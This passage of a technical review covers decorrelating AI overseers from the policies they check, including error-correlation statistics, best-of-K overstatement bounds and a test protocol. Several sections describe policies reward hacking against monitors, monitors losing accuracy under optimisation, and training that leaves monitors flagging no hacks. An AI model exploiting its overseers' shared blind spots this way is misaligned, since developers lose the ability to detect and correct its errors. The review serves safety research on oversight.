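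To build such a group, Halpern and colleagues trained each new reward model on the gap between the real vote shares and those the existing group predicted, then adjusted all the weights. Groups of two to four models often matched the votes better than any single model could if it always picked a side. The models also ranked new answers differently, which shows that fine-tuning can produce judges with distinct preferences even when they all start from the same language model.

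But these judges have different tastes and don't necessarily make different errors. When 30% of people prefer B, a judge that also prefers B isn't making a mistake. Two judges might disagree about tone or length and still both accept the same false claim. To use the method for oversight, a developer would have to replace the votes with correctness labels, which would make it a form of boosting.

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that mixed panels of monitors, some made different by fine-tuning, gained more than panels of identical monitors.

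### Different or only better

The direct experiment would train an overseer with a penalty on the correlation between its errors and the policy's, but no published study appears to have done this. In the closest work, Yunis applies such a penalty to language models in an ensemble, and Chakrabarti and Balachundhar apply one to parallel streams within one model. More generally, Gorbett and colleagues describe the assumption that a checker fails differently from the model it checks as "almost never tested".

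The lack of a penalty on error correlation may matter little for an overseer that only accepts or rejects work. Such an overseer can lower its error correlation with the policy just by rejecting more correct work. If the developer prevents this by fixing the false-alarm rate, the penalty would favour the same overseers as the recipe does and would need the same labels.

The more useful evidence comes from studies that move an overseer from one policy to another. If the overseer has learned one policy's particular errors, it should do worse on a different policy. In several studies it did almost as well:

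- *PromptPort* (2026) trained a verifier for data extraction on outputs from four models and tested it on six. Its score was 0.874 or 0.884, depending on which models it had not seen, compared with 0.890 when it had trained on all six. The test pooled familiar and new models, so the loss on the new ones may be larger than this suggests.
- *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) produced verifiers in the form of short programs, using GPT-4.1's outputs. They often worked well on other models' outputs, though a few brought no gain or did slight harm.
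- *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier system in which one model learned to correct another's drafts. It worked about as well on a larger model's drafts as a corrector trained specifically for that model.

Other studies found that the source of the errors matters. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) used verifiers to help choose a robot's actions. Two robot policies each improved with their own verifier, but neither clearly improved when the verifiers were swapped. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained language models to check their own factual answers and to abstain when unsure. A model trained on examples from a different model family too often gave wrong answers when it should have abstained. This is a special case, because the model was learning to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which another model's examples can't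 show.

*SWE-RM* comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trained verifiers for coding agents on solutions from the agent they would check, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from a mixture. Training on the agent's own solutions sometimes gave the best result on a single measure, such as choosing the best of several solutions from Qwen3-Coder-Max, but the mixture gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and ranking. A developer who trains only on one policy's errors may therefore get an overseer that is slightly better at checking that policy but less reliable in general.

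A full control would train two overseers from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same number of errors. One would learn from policy A's errors and the other from policy B's. Both would then check new outputs from both policies at the same false-alarm rate. With invented numbers, the miss rates might be:

| Overseer | On policy A | On policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% |
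| Trained on A's errors | 20% | 28% |
| Trained on B's errors | 28% | 20% |

Training on A's errors reduces the miss rate on A by 20 percentage points. Training on B's errors reduces the same miss rate by 12 points, so only the remaining 8 come from fitting the overseer to A. Without the last row, a developer would attribute all 20 points to that fit. The two overseers also have to be compared on B, because if A's errors were simply more informative, the overseer trained on them would do better on both policies.

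## Whether the difference lasts when the policy is optimised against the overseer

An overseer's miss rate on a fixed policy can rise once a developer uses the overseer to train that policy, even if the overseer never changes. Suppose the policy gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and the overseer catches 80 of those errors, misses 20 and raises no false alarms. The miss rate is 20% and the error correlation is 0.43. Training then penalises the 80 errors the overseer catches and rewards the 20 it misses. If the policy stops making the 80 errors and keeps making the 20, the miss rate rises to 100% and the error correlation to 1.

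The policy in this example has still improved, from 100 errors to 20. But it could also learn to make the rewarded errors more often, since they may be easier to produce than correct work. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of reward models, for example, the policies moved towards errors that all the models in an ensemble shared.

The miss rate can also rise simply because the policy gets stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one of them, the miss rate of a verifier that had no reference answer rose from 32% to 83% as the model it checked improved.

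### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a panel of judges is *best-of-K* selection, which Eisenstein and colleagues used on summaries. The policy writes K answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and choosing the highest average favours answers with positive errors, so the panel tends to overrate the winner.

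Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error across answers. The winner's score then overstates its quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. This assumes that the errors average zero and are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v.

For any positive λ, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of e raised to λ times each of the K errors. By assumption, each term in that sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2), so the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the formula. The bound also applies to the winner's error, since that cannot exceed the largest error.

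Correlation between the judges affects the limit through v. If J judges' errors each have variance 1 and their average correlation is r, then v = 1/J + (J − 1)r/J, which is 1 divided by the number of effective votes. For four judges, v is 0.625 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.25 at zero. The limits, in standard deviations of one judge's error, are:

| Answers to choose from | One judge | Four judges, correlation 0.5 | Four judges, correlation 0 |
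|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 2.04 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.08 | 1.32 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 1.86 |

With 32 answers, removing the correlation lowers the limit from about 2.1 to about 1.3. But the limit keeps rising as the developer samples more answers, and with about 5,800 answers the uncorrelated panel also reaches 2.1. Adding judges helps less than removing the correlation. If the correlation stays at 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the limit only to 1.86 with 32 answers.

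The overstatement is usually well below the limit, partly because the winning answer is not always the one with the largest error. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

They also measured errors in real reward models, using a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. Adding a second judge slightly reduced the largest error among the answers, but that error still grew as the number of answers rose from 2 to 32. It went from 0.23 to 1.16 with one judge and from 0.17 to 1.02 with two.

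### A test of every panel of five judges

Afrin and Shihab then tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, 120 of which were used for the final test. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems where the winning answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139) on the judges' common scale.

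They also compared ways of combining the five judges' scores:

| Rule | Problems with a correct winner, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Adjustment for hidden influences that the judges share | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score from any judge | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to offset correlated errors | 13 |

No rule did significantly better than the plain mean. The last rule, which comes closest to decorrelating the judges after they are built, gained one problem. About 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and even the best rules picked a correct answer on fewer than a third of those. The policy solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the comparison might come out differently with a strong policy.

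The limit also applies to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors remain as small and as balanced as before, given everything the search has already tried. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the judges overrate, so that the judges' average error on its answers is no longer zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude such training from their guarantee.

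### Judges used during reinforcement learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let it earn full reward without solving the problem. Exploiting such a loophole is called *reward hacking*. A judge read each answer, and Qwen3-4B lost reward if the judge flagged the answer as a hack. They ran each setup ten times.

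They compared four judges from different developers, all with the same prompt. The first three columns of figures come from a fixed set of 1,577 answers. The last shows how much each judge's accuracy fell in three runs in which the policy trained against Qwen3-235B alone:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Miss rate before | False-alarm rate before | Fall in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
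| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 33% | 3.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 16% | 11.1% | 34% (19–50%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 13% | 4.7% | 33% (14–51%) |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 33% | 4.2% | 30% (12–48%) |

Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost identically on the fixed answers, but policies trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against Qwen solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy when the policy trained against them, although Wong and colleagues want to see more judges tested. Even the miss rate at a similar false-alarm rate, the fairest comparison on a fixed policy, did not predict which judge would stay accurate when a policy trained against it.

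The other three judges lost roughly three-quarters as much accuracy as Qwen did, even though they played no part in the Qwen runs. Having different developers therefore gave them only limited protection. The intervals are wide, and Wong and colleagues caution that the result may be an artefact of judges or prompts that were too weak.

A change in the mix of answers may also explain part of the fall. Hacks made up about 37% of the fixed answers. If every answer were a hack, Qwen's accuracy would drop from 86% to 67% even if its miss rate stayed the same. The same shift would lower Kimi's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, much less than the fall in the table. Nobody had trained any of these judges to differ from the others or from the policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether a deliberately trained difference would last longer.

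Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, a hack earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of them nine times out of ten, so it averaged 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The policy could not raise that 0.8 by hacking differently, because the monitor's errors followed no pattern.

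A real overseer's errors follow patterns, and nobody can build one whose errors don't without already knowing the truth. But comparing the two suggests that, to protect an overseer during training, it is better to aim for few errors that the policy can learn to trigger than for low error correlation with today's policy.

Using different evidence was not enough either, since most runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a probe on the policy's activations. By contrast, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that lowering the reward when a monitor raised an alarm kept hacking low in all three runs, both with a linear probe and with a second type of monitor. After training, both monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking answers.

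Putting the monitor's score directly into the training loss had the opposite effect. After this training, the monitor flagged none of the supplied answers in any run, whichever of four monitors the researchers used. The tests replayed these answers to the trained models, so they do not show how well the monitors would detect hacks in new answers the models wrote themselves.

Wong and colleagues got better results by combining a more capable judge, a stricter threshold and easier training problems. Compared with training without a monitor, this reduced hacking by 23 percentage points on medical questions and 86 points on short biographies. The original judge had not reduced hacking on the biographies, and the improvement there required both the stricter threshold and the more capable judge.

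### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A verifier that shares the policy's errors rewards them during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. One study they review, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), tested the extreme case, in which the answer key consisted of the model's own mistakes.

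Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels do more harm than earlier work had suggested. They rechecked the earlier data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 percentage points lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels. Across five benchmarks, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

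The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to give the answers that the wrong labels rewarded. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. Zhu and Kang tried five methods designed to correct for noisy rewards, and none helped. With half the labels wrong, all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary training on correct labels.

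These figures do not show that matching the model's errors made the labels more harmful. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares wrong labels that match the policy's own errors with wrong labels that don't. In this kind of training, the policy answers each problem several times, and the update reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Training therefore makes a wrong label more common if the policy sometimes gives that answer, but if the policy never gives it, every answer scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

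Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of wrong label. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards it averaged:

| Share of labels wrong | Wrong labels that the policy produces | Wrong labels that it is unlikely to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.5 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 36.8 |
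| 90% | 21.7 | 36.2 |

This is the clearest evidence that, at the same error rate, a verifier does less damage if its errors differ from the policy's. The gap was small over the middle of the range but larger on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where the scores with half the labels wrong were 49.1 and 57.2.

The unmatched labels were also an extreme case, since a real verifier rarely makes errors that the policy would almost never make. Errors that differ from the policy's can also do more harm than shared ones. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, their model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training, and worse than when the labels were its own mistakes, possibly because a model can still hit a random number by luck and be rewarded for it.

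The damage also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. A Llama model deteriorated once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems.

### Retraining the overseer as the policy changes

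A fixed reward model is trained on the outputs of an early policy but then scores the outputs of later policies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by retraining the reward model during the policy's training. The method gives each original example more weight if the current policy is more likely to produce it than the original policy was. Retraining only once every several policy updates was enough to improve significantly on earlier methods for summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting adds no labels, so the reward model can learn little from it about outputs that the original policy almost never produced.

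*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds in which developers collect new human feedback, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The policy exploited the reward model less in later rounds, but each round brought a smaller gain. Restarting the policy from its base model each round was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from exploiting the reward model in early rounds.

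Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a study that retrained a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. The average number of wrong acceptances during the policy's training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. But further optimisation can find errors that the retraining didn't cover. A new search found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Some newer methods update the reward model without waiting for human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains it on groups of answers that the current policy has just written, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also gives it access to the policy's internal activations. Both let the reward model adapt as the policy changes, but it may also pick up the policy's mistakes, as Chen and Pan found when an image model's judge supplied its own labels.

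Yang and colleagues tested how far a policy can correct the labels it is trained on. Their method replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent as training continues. When half the labels matched the policy's errors, the method raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9. When 90% matched, it mostly failed, raising the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about where the model had started. The method worked when the policy could already find many of the right answers.

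Trusted checks work better, but they may have to be frequent. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers replaced a flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Preventing the worst failures required the perfect verifier on every second training step, and even then the policy kept producing the behaviour that the flawed verifier rewarded.

### Keeping one overseer out of training

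A developer can also keep one overseer out of training and use it only to measure how far the policy has exploited the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to compare scores from the reward model used in training with scores from a held-out one. If only the first model's scores keep rising, the gap shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from that model's errors.

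Comparison with a held-out overseer works only to the extent that its errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, comparing the training judge with the other three would have revealed only about a quarter of its loss of accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning models also fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard of quality.

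A better measure uses different evidence, such as the hidden tests that Wong and colleagues had for every programming problem, which let them quantify the judges' losses. A developer without such tests could at least have experts regularly label a random sample of recent outputs and track the miss rate on those.

The developer must also avoid using the held-out overseer to choose which policy to keep. Training 32 versions of a policy and releasing the one that this overseer scores highest is best-of-32 selection, so the top score is likely to be too high for the same reason as before. The developer then needs another overseer, or new expert labels, to measure the selected version.

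## How to measure whether decorrelation was achieved

Training can change how often an overseer agrees with a policy, or how strongly their errors correlate, without changing how many of the policy's errors get through. To find out whether an overseer has really learned to fail differently, developers mostly use four statistics:

- *Raw agreement* is how often two models give the same answer.
- The *error correlation* compares their lists of right and wrong answers.
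- *Agreement when both err* is how often they give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong.
- The *tetrachoric correlation* estimates the link between two hidden, continuous tendencies to err.

### What each statistic leaves out

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on every question and errs when that score falls below a threshold. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate it for pairs of test questions, and the same method works for pairs of models. First, the method sets each model's threshold to match its error rate. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is −1.28, because a tenth of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. Then it finds the correlation between the hidden scores that best reproduces how often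 both models err, only one errs, or neither does.

This extra work corrects for a flaw in the ordinary correlation. Two models can agree perfectly about which questions are hard and still have a very low correlation if one says "yes" far more often than the other (*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, 2026).

None of this makes the tetrachoric correlation a measure of safety. Suppose a policy and an overseer each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the overseer rejects any answer that differs from its own:

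| Pair | Policy wrong | Overseer wrong | Both wrong | Raw agreement | Error correlation | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models with independent errors | 300 | 300 | 90 | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| Two better models with independent errors | 100 | 100 | 10 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| The better policy with an excellent overseer | 100 | 10 | 10 | 91% | 0.30 | 1 |

The two weak models agree least and their errors are uncorrelated, but they let through the most errors. Raw agreement is higher for the other pairs mainly because two accurate models are usually both right.

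The excellent overseer and the overseer with independent errors each let through ten errors, but the excellent overseer never rejects a correct answer, while the other rejects 90. The excellent overseer still scores worse on both correlations because the policy shares all of its few errors.

Agreement when both err is useless for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong always agree. Kim and colleagues chose it for questions with more options because two models do not score higher merely for both being right. But it ignores how often both are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 of them have a rate of 60%. Another two that are both wrong on only ten questions and match on nine have a rate of 90%, although only nine errors would get past a verifier that compares their answers, rather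 than 60.

Tieman and Markou report the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They correct the second figure for tempting wrong answers, but the first still rises if some questions are harder than others.

### Separating accuracy from difference

Error rates limit how high the error correlation can go. For two models with error rates p and q, where p is the smaller, Gorbett and colleagues give the maximum as

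(p − pq) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

With error rates of 1% and 10%, the maximum correlation is 0.30, the value for the excellent overseer above. Gorbett and colleagues divide the observed correlation by the maximum to show how much of the possible overlap occurs. They also report the share of the better overseer's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. That share averaged 39% with one kind of probe and 43% with the other.

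Their most useful step is to report the joint failures expected under independence separately from the excess due to correlation. This split shows why mass-mean probes had fewer joint failures than text verdicts in the comparison described earlier. The independent part fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the correlated part barely moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%. A developer who saw only the total might have thought that the probes' errors were less correlated. The split is imperfect because the correlated part also shrinks when accuracy improves and the correlation stays the same.

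Shared difficulty is harder to remove, because estimates of it depend on which models the analysis includes. Jo and colleagues found this with OpenAI's models and again with 40 random forests that predict people's incomes. The forests' errors looked almost uncorrelated until the analysis included other kinds of model.

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as expected, repeat the analysis under several reasonable choices, and investigate any differences. When they did this for the larger of their two language-model leaderboards, the models formed two groups that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real.

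Testing one training method is easier because the developer can have the old and new overseers check the same outputs from the same policy. Both then face the same difficulty, so difficulty cannot explain a change in joint failures.

### Why pairs of models are not enough

For one policy and one overseer, the two error rates and the error correlation determine the number of joint failures exactly. This is no longer true with a second overseer. Chen proves it with three models that are each wrong half the time and whose errors are uncorrelated in every pair. Let one of them be the policy. The four combinations of errors by the policy and the first overseer are equally likely, and the second overseer errs in one of two ways:

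| Policy | First overseer | Second overseer, if the total number of errors is always even | Second overseer, if it is always odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

If the number of models wrong on each item is always even, all three are never wrong together, so the two overseers between them catch every policy error. If the number is always odd, all three are wrong a quarter of the time, so the overseers miss half of the policy's errors. Any statistic based on pairs, including effective votes, is the same in both cases.

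Average correlation can also mislead for real panels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. They found that errors shared by most judges affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and that the two patterns need different voting methods.

The co-failure rate therefore has to come from a direct count. In Chen's test of 67 models on competition mathematics, the count was 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen compared this with what several statistical models predict from the pairs:

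| Statistical model | Predicted co-failure rate |
|---|---|
| One shared hidden factor, fitted with the ordinary error correlation (0.53) | 0.16% |
| One shared hidden factor, fitted with the tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% |
| A separate tetrachoric correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| A model that allows more joint failures at the extreme | 2.6% |

Using the ordinary correlation by mistake would make the true rate look 32 times too high, when the real excess is a little over twofold. Chen attributes this excess to a few problems that defeat every model. Suppose all models fail on 5% of problems, and on the rest each fails independently 20% of the time. The co-failure rate for m models is then

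0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m.

This rate is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five, and it never falls below 5%, however large the group. A statistical model based on normally distributed hidden scores predicts that the rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, the gap between prediction and observation also grew with group size, from no gap for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

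The test format also affects how often models are found to fail together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When 18 models answered 79 of these questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on ten, or 12.7%. A smaller group is more likely to fail together, but multiple choice also lets models guess the right answer without knowing it. Five AI judges marked the open answers, and the share of questions that all 18 models failed ranged from 3.8% to 24.1%, depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

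Hidden-score models can still work well for small panels. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu fitted a *Gaussian copula* to 12 language models' judgments of 8,366 true-or-false statements from medical exam questions. This is the same kind of model that predicted 2.3% in Chen's test. The copula closely reproduced how many models were wrong at once, including the rare cases in which nine or more were. The two results are compatible because this panel was much smaller than Chen's and true-or-false questions leave more room for lucky guesses.

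The copula also shows why adding models stops helping. Each hidden score combines a part that all the models share with a part of its own. In a large vote, the models' own parts cancel and only the shared part remains. If every model has error rate ε and every pair has tetrachoric correlation r, the error rate of even an unlimited panel cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For models that are wrong 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.55, the average in this test, the floor is about 13%.

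Turkmen and colleagues used these ideas to choose panels. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the truth, given the answers already available. Its best panel, with five models, was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for choosing models by accuracy alone. A rule that penalised similar answers picked weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model was wrong on about 17% of statements, so even careful selection gained very little.

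### Errors that the judges' scores cannot reveal

Counting joint failures requires correct labels. The judges' own scores cannot replace them, because they cannot reveal a common-mode error, and the proof by Afrin and Shihab is short. Write each judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, sⱼ = q + eⱼ. Then choose any amount h, which may vary from answer to answer, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

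sⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h).

If three judges score an answer 7, 8 and 9, the answer may deserve an 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or a 5, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish them.

Disagreement between judges is weak evidence that training has decorrelated them. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. For J judges, the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while their expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c. Training that only adds independent noise to each judge would therefore increase disagreement, leave the shared error in place and make the average less accurate.

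A developer can find some shared errors without labels by checking for answers that can't all be correct. Gorbett and colleagues gave overseers pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. An overseer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two overseers each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, so the number of such pairs is a lower bound on their joint failures.

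For text verdicts, this minimum covered 71% to 98% of the joint failures, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from a general tendency to say yes, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, the minimum covered only 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets. The check does not detect cases where both overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are consistent. Training overseers to be consistent could therefore reduce the minimum without reducing the errors they share.

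### How a noisy reference imitates shared error

Most tests compare judges with a reference, such as an expert's mark or the score of a stronger model. If the reference is imperfect, the judges look more alike than they are. Let the reference be q + n, where n is its own error. A judge's measured error is then

sⱼ − (q + n) = eⱼ − n.

Measuring judges against a noisy reference subtracts the reference's error, n, from every judge's measured error. If n is independent of the judges' errors, it adds its variance to the covariance between each pair of judges' measured errors. Two judges with independent errors would therefore appear to have an error correlation of 0.5 if the reference's error had the same variance as theirs.

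Wrong labels also make overseers' errors look more correlated when their verdicts are scored as right or wrong. If 1% of the labels in a test are wrong, two perfect overseers will appear to fail on exactly those cases, and their measured error correlation will be 1.

Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference can remove this false correlation. If the references have errors n₁ and n₂, measure one judge against the first and the other judge against the second. The covariance is

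Cov(eⱼ − n₁, eₖ − n₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − Cov(eⱼ, n₂) − Cov(n₁, eₖ) + Cov(n₁, n₂).

If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. In simulations, the method's estimate was within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level.

Real references may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab held out two judges from different model families as references. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders. If both references made the same mistake, it would remain in the result and look like an error shared by the judges being tested. Afrin and Shihab consider the correction most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact check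 and a separate judge.

### How many labelled cases are enough

Finding no joint failures in a small test proves little. If the true rate is β, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − β)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. With 300 cases the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. For the 130 science questions, none of which all 52 models failed, it is 2.3%. Chen reports 3% because the calculation for a two-sided interval uses about 3.7 instead of 3.

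Only the policy's errors count toward the sample size for the overseer's miss rate. If the policy errs 2% of the time, finding 300 errors takes about 15,000 labelled outputs. If the overseer misses none of those errors, its miss rate is probably below 1%, and joint failures probably make up less than 0.02% of all outputs.

Comparing two overseers also takes many errors. Suppose training lowers the miss rate from 20% to 15%. A developer who tests each overseer on a separate set of errors needs about 900 per set to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. Testing both on the same set takes about 310 errors if 7.5% of them are caught only by the new overseer and 2.5% only by the old one.

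Estimating the size of a shared error can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to try to put an upper limit on the variance of a panel's error. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

Adding judges cannot make up for having too few labels if the analysis treats the judges' verdicts as independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

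### Using dependence instead of removing it

A developer who knows which judges tend to err together can account for this when combining their votes, without retraining the judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges. The first and third usually agree, and the second usually differs from them. Suppose the first votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A method that uses each judge's accuracy but assumes their errors are independent gives "yes" a probability of 97%. The correct probability is 4%, because this unusual combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the right answer is "no".

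Their method uses an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. For each possible right answer, the logarithm of the probability of a set of votes is, up to a constant,

the sum of hⱼJⱼ over the judges + the sum of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ over the pairs.

hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If the Wⱼₖ values are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted yes together.

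Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to the votes of six language models, without using the correct labels. The accuracies on new cases were:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same links | Ising model, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
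| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli and Afrin and Shihab obtained with weights chosen to offset correlated errors. But the larger gains come from comparing ways to combine the same six judges, so they do not show whether the panel beats its best member.

The method can work without labels only because it assumes the votes follow an Ising model. If all six judges confidently accept the same false claim, their votes may look just like correct agreement. A policy trained against the panel could also learn to produce errors that change which judges fail together, and the developer would then have to refit the Ising model.

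### A test protocol

A fair test of an overseer trained to fail differently would have six steps:

1. *Build the alternatives.* Train a control from the same starting model on the same data, but without the reward for difference. Add a stronger single overseer that uses as much compute per output as the new overseer or panel. A weak baseline can make diversity look better than it is. Across all 455 trios of 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote was on average ten percentage points worse than the trio's best member on the harder benchmark. When Chen instead compared models of similar quality, and gave each side three answers per question, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points.
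2. *Label fresh outputs from the policy.* Use a trusted check that none of the overseers has learned from. Have a second, independent check review every apparent joint failure, since wrong labels can imitate them.
3. *Fix the false-alarm rate.* Use separate outputs to set each overseer's threshold. The threshold alone can have a large effect: pairs of Gorbett and colleagues' text overseers both accepted 30.2% of false claims at their default thresholds, but 13.3% once the researchers had matched how often they said yes to the probes' rate.
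4. *Count misses on the same errors.* For a panel, also count the errors that every member misses.
5. *Hold back whole types of error.* Gorbett and colleagues' detector for shared errors ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones, where guessing would score 50%.
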